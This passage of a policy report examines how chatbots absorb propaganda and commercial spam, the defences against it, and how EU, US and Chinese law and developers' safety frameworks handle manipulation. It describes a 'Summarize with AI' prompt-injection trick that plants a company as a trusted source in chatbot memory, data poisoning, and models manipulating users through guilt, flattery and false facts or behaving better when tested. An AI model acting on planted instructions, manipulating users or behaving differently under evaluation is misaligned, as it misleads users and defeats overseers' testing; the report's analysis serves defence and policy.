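To estimate how often people encounter planted claims, researchers would need to know what people ask chatbots. If, hypothetically, one in 200 questions about the war concerned a data void, then even at GDI's rate of 70%, a contested claim from such a void would appear in only 0.35% of answers about the war. Chatbot companies could supply the real figure but have not, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that they publish aggregated usage data. The best available substitute is Greene and Shapiro's finding that agreement fell further on ordinary questions about Ukraine.

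Asking each question only once adds another source of error, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's answers differed in 17% of cases on whether they supported the false claim, compared with 3% to 4% for the other three chatbots.

### Deliberate grooming or ordinary search results

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, rather than grooming, explain most of the propaganda they found. They reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of questions, but they cited it only on narrow topics that major media had not covered.

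The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. A flood of planted pages would also show up first where they had little competition, as the dozen pages about the bridge did, so the pattern fits grooming that works only in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the same topics, and that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure ones. But anyone who publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without aiming at them. The evidence shows fairly well what makes planted pages succeed, but not what the publisher intended.

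In an experiment reported by Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, researchers deliberately posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, so their intention is not in question. Within a week, four tools cited the concept. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. An invented concept is a complete data void, since nobody else has written about it.

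StratCom's audit does not fit either explanation well. The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest came from Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a general shortage of reliable pages cannot be the main cause. The more likely cause is how the assistants choose among pages in Russian. The problem is not limited to Latvia, since 20.9% of the Russian-language answers in a similar test on the 2026 Swedish election cited hostile-state sources. However, Latvia's Russian-language media seem to make it worse.

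ISD, by contrast, found that the language of the question made little difference, according to Ridl, a website about Russia. The two results are compatible because ISD used English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and Russian state media compete with large independent presses in those languages. Chatbots may also cite state media articles because those are the ones they can open. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that quality newspapers usually charge for their articles or block AI companies from collecting them, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free.

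StratCom also found that exposure did not rise before the Latvian election, and took this as a sign that the differences came mainly from retrieval and not from coordinated interference. This is good evidence against a campaign timed for the vote, but weaker evidence against a permanent one, because a network that publishes at the same rate all year would produce a constant level of exposure. The 1% figure is more informative on that point, though researchers can count only the covert sites they know about.

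These findings suggest that grooming currently explains a small share of the propaganda in chatbots' answers. Overstating that share can do harm. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets, and that alarm about disinformation can lower people's trust in reliable news.

### Companies that write for chatbots

Businesses, and not only foreign powers, try to manipulate chatbots' answers. They have long tried to rank higher in search results, and many now pay for "generative engine optimisation", which aims to get a brand into those answers. Some of this is harmless, such as publishing an accurate product description in a form that software can easily extract.

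Some of the material planted for chatbots is fraudulent. In March 2026, an exposé in China revealed that agencies were publishing promotional articles in bulk, with fake reviews and invented medical experts, for chatbots to find. AI platforms ended up recommending a smart wristband that did not exist. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade was continuing under milder names such as "source management". An agency typically asks chatbots the questions a customer is likely to ask, publishes its material, then asks again and counts the job as done if the brand now appears. Smaller brands are especially keen on the service because chatbots would otherwise be unlikely to mention them.

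Other companies plant their material where people expect to find independent opinions. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health, spammed a Reddit forum to influence chatbots' answers. Anyone who asks a chatbot about peptides may then be given a seller's claims as the experience of ordinary users.

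A subtler method is for a company to publish a list of the best companies in its industry and rank itself first. Rijo (2026), in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, reports that AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited the brand's own list, compared with 19% otherwise. The recommendation rate was 7% rather than 4%. These figures come from a vendor and don't establish that the lists caused the difference, because a chatbot is more likely to cite a company's page when the question already concerns that company. Still, a chatbot's summary may omit who wrote the list, which a person visiting the page could see and use to discount the ranking.

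Microsoft (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on search. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's own chatbot with a request already filled in. The request contains both a prompt for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the chatbot saves the instruction in its memory, a store of notes about the user that it draws on in later conversations. Dana could click such a button on a builder's website in March and receive a slanted answer about contractors in June. This is a form of prompt injection, and its effect lasts until someone deletes the note.

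Microsoft reviewed 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. These were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many recommendations they changed. How well they worked varied between assistants and over time.

Commercial manipulation may well affect more answers than political propaganda does. Product questions are often narrow, so a planted claim competes with few independent pages, and it only has to reach people who already intend to buy something. This comparison is a guess, because nobody has yet audited commercial manipulation on the scale of the propaganda studies.

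### Blocking sites, labelling sources and declining to answer

The most obvious remedy is an exclusion list of sites that a chatbot may not use. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, the search results for 30 of 34 answers included at least one of those sites. With it, the results for only one answer did. But the list had no detectable effect on whether the answers agreed with the false claim. Ten of 34 agreed in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

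The result was probably disappointing because the same claims remain on other sites. NewsGuard warns, according to Techdirt, that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains and mostly republishes falsehoods from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Blocking every Pravda site would leave those originals in place. Lists should work better against the openly state-run sources that dominated StratCom's results, which are well known and seldom change addresses. They are of little use against thousands of ordinary businesses or a forum where most posts are genuine.

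Excluding state-controlled sources also prevents legitimate uses of them. A statement from Russia's defence ministry is excellent evidence of what the ministry claims, even if it is poor evidence of who holds a village. FDD proposes that AI companies instead give state-controlled media lower priority, so that chatbots could still use these outlets to answer questions about them. Both approaches require someone to decide which publishers to restrict, and a rule based only on state funding would also affect public broadcasters.

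Visible provenance means showing the reader where each claim came from and who controls the source. This would address StratCom's finding that assistants rarely identified hostile-state sources as such. It would also have helped with the answers in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, where a third of the 30 that cited Pravda sites without supporting a false claim presented the sites as part of a range of "conflicting reports". A label next to the claim is easy to add and keeps the information available. But it works only if readers notice it and the chatbot discloses every source it used, which Claude did not do when it searched without citing sources. For planted memories, the equivalent is a page where users can inspect and delete what the chatbot has stored. Microsoft offers one, along with filters that try to separate the user's instructions from text that came from elsewhere.

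A chatbot can also decline to answer when its sources are thin, which would have prevented the worst answers about Talarico and Volnoye. A developer could require two independent sources before a chatbot states a contested fact. But independence is hard to establish, since one author may have written all dozen pages about the bridge tax under a dozen names. The rule would also suppress true answers. If the council's notice is the only page with the right figure, Dana would get no answer until the newspaper wrote about it. People in small towns or with rare illnesses would get such refusals most often.

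Saying that the evidence is thin seems better than saying nothing. In its answer on Volnoye, Claude reported the claim, its only source and the lack of confirmation. Some search engines already display warnings on such topics, though inconsistently. Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing these warnings on to the chatbots that use the search results.

They also recommend filling data voids before someone else does, by supporting journalism on neglected subjects. Doing this for a whole country is expensive, and it helps chatbots only if they can access the articles. Newspapers have good financial reasons to refuse that access. Filling the void on a single question is much cheaper. Dana's council could publish the 4% figure on an open page, with the calculation for a typical house, on the day it proposes the tax.

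## Laws that forbid manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids some kinds of manipulation. The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each ban with examples. They recommend reading the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The Commission noted in its announcement of the guidelines (2025) that they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

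### What the ban on manipulation requires

Article 5(1)(a) forbids companies and other organisations to supply or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
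4. The result causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.
5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Subliminal techniques work below the level of awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, for instance by exploiting a bias. The Commission's first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had the other two added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

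The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training, as the chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings did. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, also includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. However, incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

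Behaviour counts as distorted only if it changes substantially. Authorities can act before this happens if a technique is likely to cause it. They normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If a system tailors its messages closely to one person, they can consider the effect on that person instead.

To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the system might be affecting them. The guidelines extend this to forming opinions and beliefs, although the Act mentions only decisions. They exclude lawful persuasion, which may appeal to reason or emotion but is open about its aims and gives accurate information.

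Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They place it outside the ban, even though it causes some stress, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

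The causal link depends largely on what the provider could have foreseen and whether it took precautions. A provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events it could not have known about. Randomised experiments are a good way to show that a technique is likely to change behaviour, but few last long enough to measure serious harm.

### People who are easier to exploit

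Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A violation also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but authorities need not identify a manipulative technique or show that it impaired an informed decision. The Act's premise is that these people are already less able to protect themselves.

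The guidelines give the example of a toy that praises children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. Loneliness does not count as a social situation, since anyone can be lonely. This leaves out many of the adults who might depend most on a companion chatbot, although the general ban on manipulation may still protect them.

### Applying the bans to four cases

Suppose Dana's town is in the EU. The table gives the most likely result for four kinds of influence described earlier.

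| Case | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A feed that moves political views | No significant harm to a particular person | Outside the bans |
| A companion chatbot that uses guilt to keep people talking | The harm is usually small | Outside, except in severe cases |
| A chatbot that argues with false facts | The falsehoods may be incidental, and the harm depends on the subject | Inside for some financial and health advice, mostly outside for politics |
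| Someone who plants false pages for chatbots to find | The publisher neither supplies nor operates the chatbot | Outside |

A feed ranked by an algorithm is an AI system, but ranking posts by predicted replies is probably not a purposefully manipulative technique. The guidelines class personalised recommendations as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have some control over it. Even if an authority decided otherwise, a shift in policy views of 0.12 standard deviations, like the one on X, is hard to call a substantial distortion. A change of opinion about a tax or a president is also not a physical, psychological or financial injury. Such an injury would be easier to show if a feed drove a particular user towards violence or self-harm.

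The companion chatbot comes closest to falling under the ban. Making someone feel guilty for saying goodbye exploits an emotional weakness, and the ban can apply even when the user recognises the tactic. The guidelines describe a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. But they also describe one that uses human-like features to increase engagement, and place it outside the ban because serious harm is unlikely. The needy reply in the companion-app experiment kept people only 26 seconds longer on average, so an authority would need evidence of dependence or more serious harm. It would probably need less evidence if the user were 13, because the guidelines accept less risk for children.

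Whether the ban covers a chatbot's false statements depends largely on why the chatbot made them. Ordinary errors may fall outside the ban if the provider warns users, has safeguards and does not intend the system for sensitive settings such as health or elections. A campaign that instructed a chatbot to invent evidence would have a weak claim to this exception. But a voter who changed her mind about basic income after hearing invented statistics would still not have suffered the kind of harm the ban requires. The ban would probably apply if the chatbot had persuaded her to put her savings into a fraudulent fund.

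The opponent who plants a dozen pages about the bridge tax does not supply or operate the chatbot that repeats them. If he wrote the pages with AI, he used an AI system to deceive people, but an authority would still have to show significant harm. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties, unless their activity is criminal. The chatbot's provider could argue that the pages were an outside factor. Each published audit weakens this defence, because providers can now foresee that someone will plant such pages.

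No authority has tested these predictions in a published case. In another post in its series, the Future of Privacy Forum reports that a year after the bans took effect, authorities had announced no enforcement action under any of them. It adds that enforcement power is split among many national bodies. The Act's first enforcement test came only in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and concerned the hacking of other companies by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic rather than manipulation. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

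### Is the harm threshold too high?

One criticism of the threshold is that it ignores process harm. The smoking chatbot bypasses its users' reasoning without their knowledge, and the guidelines permit it because the results are good. The threshold also makes a system hard to test before launch, when developers can observe its tactics but not its consequences. Akbulut and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to measure manipulative tactics as well as outcomes.

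They also warn that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. If a companion app held people for an extra 26 seconds at each of 10 million goodbyes a day, it would take about 72,000 hours of their time every day. The number of people affected counts under the guidelines, but the effect on each person must also be material and significant. Similarly, a slight push to many voters could decide a close election without significantly harming any of them.

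Defenders of the threshold reply that a wider ban would cover much ordinary advertising and speech. Most advertisements try to get people to buy something they otherwise would not, and many use emotion and selected facts, as do charity appeals and campaign leaflets. Recital 29 states that common and lawful advertising should not in itself count as harmful manipulation. Without a harm requirement, officials would have to decide which political arguments impair voters' judgment, and companies facing fines of 7% of turnover would probably remove much legitimate speech to be safe.

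This reply is convincing against a general ban on manipulation, especially in politics, but weaker against a ban on specific tactics in commerce. EU consumer law already forbids misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm, and companies still advertise. A rule against chatbots claiming to suffer when a customer leaves would not restrict leaflets.

### Deceptive design in EU law

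The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, takes this narrower approach. Its Article 25 forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are often called dark patterns. A typical one hides the button for cancelling a subscription. The article does not require proof of significant harm. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because users could mistake its blue check marks, which anyone could buy, for proof that X had verified an account's owner.

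Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, which leaves out many chatbots and shops, and it excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. It also regulates interfaces, a term that fits the order of posts in a feed poorly. When the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design in February 2026, it relied on the Act's separate duties to assess and reduce risks.

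On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close much of the first gap. It would forbid all traders to deceive or manipulate consumers through the design of their online interfaces, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A blacklist would name designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. The Commission could also fine traders up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for cross-border infringements. The proposal would ban loot boxes (random rewards in games) for minors and let users turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

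The proposal would probably treat the guilt-tripping companion more strictly than the AI Act does, if courts regard a chatbot's words as part of an interface. Its test of vulnerability is also broader and includes any misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A bereaved user might qualify, though a user who is merely lonely might not. But the law would cover only commercial practices, so a feed that shifts people's political views would again fall outside it.

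Much of the case for the proposal rests on harms that are small for each person. The Commission estimates that it could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That is about €30 for each of some 450 million people, too little to count as significant harm under the AI Act.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. The experiment on X partly supports her objection, because most participants had been using the algorithmic feed although they could switch it off, and switching it off did not measurably change their views. An off switch is more useful to people who want to spend less time on an app. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) also question whether the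 draft is coherent enough to protect people effectively, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

The proposal currently has no legal force. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and its rules would not apply until 12 months after the final law entered into force.

### Consumer protection and jury trials in the United States

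The United States has no general ban on manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, so the aggregate harm that the AI Act neglects can count.

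The best-known cases concern sales. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle charges that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Since October 2024 an FTC rule has also forbidden fake reviews, including those written by AI. A company that plants invented customer reviews for chatbots to find may be breaking US law, even though it doesn't run the chatbots. An opponent of the bridge tax who publishes a false figure would not be breaking it, because he isn't selling anything and the US Constitution protects most political speech, including much that is false.

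In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. By then states had begun to pass laws on these chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. It also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and it lets people injured by a violation sue for damages.

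Neither state forbids chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving. Reminders are easy to enforce and interfere little with speech, but they probably do little to reduce emotional influence, just as an AI label did not noticeably weaken the effect of flattery. A reminder every three hours would also rarely appear when a user says goodbye. The rules on suicidal thoughts matter more because they address the most serious harm.

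Courts have begun to hold platforms liable for how they design their products. Federal law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs instead sued over features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer-protection law, in a case over whether the company had misled people about its platforms' dangers to children.

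The California verdict shows that plaintiffs can win without a special law on manipulation if they prove a serious injury to a particular person. Like the AI Act, however, such lawsuits do little for people with slight injuries. The verdict also does not bind other juries, and it is weaker evidence of what a feed does to the average user than an experiment would be.

### China's rules on feeds and human-like AI

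China regulates algorithms directly, through provisions on algorithmic recommendation that took effect in March 2022. They forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They also forbid providers to fake accounts, likes or comments, or to manipulate search rankings and lists of trending topics to influence public opinion. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations. None of these rules requires proof of significant harm, so the provisions cover more of the four cases than the AI Act does. The fines are far smaller than the Act's, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), although regulators can also suspend parts of a service.

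In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft measures for AI that imitates human personality and offers emotional interaction, and a final version took effect in July 2026. The draft prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required providers of emotional companionship to let users leave easily and without obstruction. That would directly address chatbots that use guilt to keep users from leaving, without anyone having to measure the harm.

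China's provisions also show the risk of a broad ban. They require providers to promote "mainstream" values, and the government decides which values are mainstream and which influence on public opinion counts as manipulation. A rule against using rankings to influence public opinion can give officials far more power over what people think than a rule against obstructing a goodbye.

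## Duties and safeguards for platforms and AI developers

A ban on manipulation leaves companies to find out for themselves whether their systems manipulate anyone. Other rules require them to explain their systems, assess the risks and test models before release, even if no user has complained. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind, in the Digital Services Act (DSA) for platforms and the AI Act for developers. However, much of what AI developers do about manipulation still follows policies that they wrote themselves and can change.

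### Explaining the feed and offering another one

The DSA requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some count for more than others. Users may learn little from even an accurate description. If Dana reads that her feed depends partly on how likely she is to reply, she still doesn't know how much weight replies get. In the earlier example, the order of the posts about the tax depended on that weight. She would learn more if platforms published the exact weights, but people who want to exploit the feed could read them too.

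Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The experiment on X suggests that this option may come too late for people who already follow accounts they found through the algorithm. It would probably do more good if platforms presented it when someone first joins, before she follows any recommended accounts. Platforms could also list the accounts a user found through recommendations and let her unfollow them all at once, but the DSA does not require this or require them to present the option at sign-up.

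A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological. A platform could rank posts by their total number of replies, which would still favor engagement but without personalization. Platforms can also make it hard for users to stay on a feed without profiling. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram stay on one, because the apps kept switching them back to the profiled feed.

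### Assessing risks and opening the data

The same very large platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommenders, endanger such things as elections, civic discourse, users' health and the well-being of minors. They must also consider manipulation by fake accounts. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay an independent auditor to check their work. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

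This duty covers a case that the AI Act's bans miss, because a small shift in users' political views could be a risk to civic discourse without significantly harming any one user. The DSA does not define how large a shift is acceptable, so each platform is the first to judge its own formula. Platforms may also lack the evidence to judge well, since their ordinary trials are too short to detect slow changes in what people like.

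Critics fear that officials could use a phrase as vague as "civic discourse" to pressure platforms into demoting lawful opinions. The danger is smaller because the duty covers the design of the service rather than individual posts, but any change to ranking affects which opinions spread.

Outsiders can check a platform's assessment only if they have data. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The data can include what the platform recommended and the results of its own tests, which would fill the main gap in most outside research on feeds. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets. The Commission fined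 X in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Researchers' right to data does not let them require a platform to assign users to different feeds at random, so they depend on whatever experiments the company has chosen to run. Even data without names can identify people, because a record of everything someone saw and clicked on may be unique to them. Keeping such records in a secure facility reduces the privacy risk but makes research slower and harder to repeat.

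### Manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Most do so through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act's requirements. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

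According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This is broader than the ban on manipulation in that it does not require significant harm to a particular person, but narrower in that it applies only to general-purpose models and not to ordinary feeds.

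Before releasing a model, a developer has to carry out four steps for each risk:

1. Describe scenarios in which the model could cause harm.
2. Gather evidence about the risk and test the model.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria set out in advance.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

The tests must try to bring out the model's full capabilities, with as much skill as a likely misuser would have. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the developer's safety framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation.

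These requirements suit cyberattacks better than manipulation. The Code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most tests. That is long enough to measure how much a conversation changes people's views, but the persuasion experiments took months to measure how much of that change lasted. Testers also need human participants, because Akbulut and colleagues showed that counting manipulative tactics is not enough. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave better in tests than with users.

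The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the wording on manipulation as too abstract to act on. It proposes naming concrete threats, such as personalised advertisements or fake calls that discourage people from voting. Such a list would be easier to check, but it would omit unfamiliar methods, such as the chatbot that slipped arguments about basic income into ordinary conversations.

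### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that would reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale. The company tests for early signs that a model is approaching the level. Before releasing a model that has reached it, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument that its safeguards make the risk acceptable) and get approval from an internal body.

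The company told Axios in 2025 that it had developed new tests with human participants for this purpose. In its framework, the company calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify "substantially". A shift of 13 points on a policy scale might count as substantial, but it might not if it faded within a year.

For a model that reaches the threshold, the framework recommends protecting the weights (the model's parameters) against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It does not recommend costlier protection, on the grounds that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The experiments support the claim about slow harm for single conversations, whose effects mostly fade. They only partly support the claim that society can defend itself, since people were poor at noticing which claims were false. Guarding the weights may not help much, because researchers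 trained a small downloadable model to be at least as persuasive as an older leading one.

Another weakness is that the company may consider what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single company, but several leading models are about equally persuasive, so each developer could cite the others to justify its own release. An online review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favorable overall to the latest update but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

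### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, each rated on a scale from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April 2025. A tracked category must now meet five criteria, and OpenAI said persuasion does not meet them but did not say which ones it fails. The table applies the five criteria to the evidence described earlier.

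| Criterion | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible causal path to severe harm | Yes, for instance through a manipulated election that leads to violence, but the path is long |
| Tests can measure the capability closely related to that harm | Partly: experiments measure the effect of a conversation, but not of a campaign on a country |
| The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Only in extreme scenarios |
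| The harm was not possible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Partly: canvassers could already persuade people, but not millions at once |
| The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Mostly no, since effects fade, though a country cannot easily rerun an election |

The decision is therefore defensible by OpenAI's own standard. The company also argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. It pointed to its rules against using its products for political campaigning, its investigations of covert influence operations and its work on standards for recording where content comes from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

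An argument in OpenAI's favour is that a test before release measures persuasiveness but not reach. A chatbot that changes 20 minds in every 100 conversations but talks with only 1.7% of voters would change about 0.34% of votes. One that changes one mind in 100 but talks with half the electorate would change 0.5%. A threshold based on persuasiveness would catch the first chatbot but miss the second, even though the second changes more votes.

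The case against the decision is that the remaining rules are weaker. Under the framework, OpenAI must withhold a model that crosses a high threshold until it has adequate safeguards. A usage policy only prohibits certain uses, and some customers will ignore it. OpenAI also did not keep persuasion as a research category, which would have committed it to developing better tests. The framework's bar for severe harm is also very high, on the scale of thousands of deaths. Nothing in either version would have stopped the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released ten days after the new framework, because flattery does not cause harm on that scale.

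OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation again, as a systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company prefers to monitor use after release. Monitoring can reveal an actual campaign, which a laboratory test cannot, but it may do so too late to protect an election. It also requires the company to examine people's conversations, and it does not cover models running on someone else's computers.

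### What the other developers do

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for persuasion, although it suggests that the case for a model's safety include evidence that the model has no tendency to manipulate users. The policy leaves legal duties to separate documents, and by July 2026 Anthropic's compliance framework covered harmful manipulation.

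| Developer | Voluntary policy | Position under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold | Same framework |
| OpenAI | No category since April 2025 | Names the risk but sets no levels |
| Anthropic | No threshold | Names the risk in its compliance framework |
| Meta | 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Declined to sign the Code in July 2025 |
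| xAI | 2025 framework covers malicious use and loss of control | Signed only the Code's safety chapter |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares eight developers with the Code, names safety frameworks for these five but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Legal duties seem to have prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to name manipulation as a risk. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework in December 2025 to meet a California law, its summary did not mention manipulation. By July 2026, shortly before the Commission could begin to impose fines, the summary included it. OpenAI likewise restored manipulation as a risk only in the document it wrote for regulators. Growing evidence about persuasion could also explain both changes, and neither change shows that the companies have reduced the risk.

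### Duties to protect data

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or are intended to influence how people vote. An EU campaign chatbot built to win votes on a bridge tax could fall under the rule. The general-purpose chatbot that Dana asks about the tax would not, because it isn't intended to influence votes.

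The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most of the uses they cover, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. The argument for the delay was that technical standards were not ready, so companies could not know what would count as adequate. This is a fair argument for poisoning, since no known defence against it is reliable. But attackers can act before the standards are ready, and a model trained on poisoned text today may still be in use in 2028.

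Developers of general-purpose models already have to publish a summary of their training data. Under the EU's template, most of them list the top 10% of the websites they collected text from, by amount of text. This helps newspapers and artists find out who is using their work, but it would rarely expose poisoning. A few hundred planted pages could sit on small sites outside the top 10%, and a list of addresses wouldn't show a comment planted on a large site. A more detailed list might reveal more, but it would also help attackers choose where to plant their text. The Code suggests reviewing the training data itself for signs of poisoning, as one of several possible ways to gather evidence.

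Official security guidance is more practical but voluntary. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025, advises developers to record where data came from and check that it has not changed. Developers can do this check by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. This defeats an attacker who buys an expired web address from a list of training pages and replaces its content. It does not help if the page already contained poisoned data when the developer first computed the hash, as would be the case with most planted comments.

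### Labels on artificial speakers and texts

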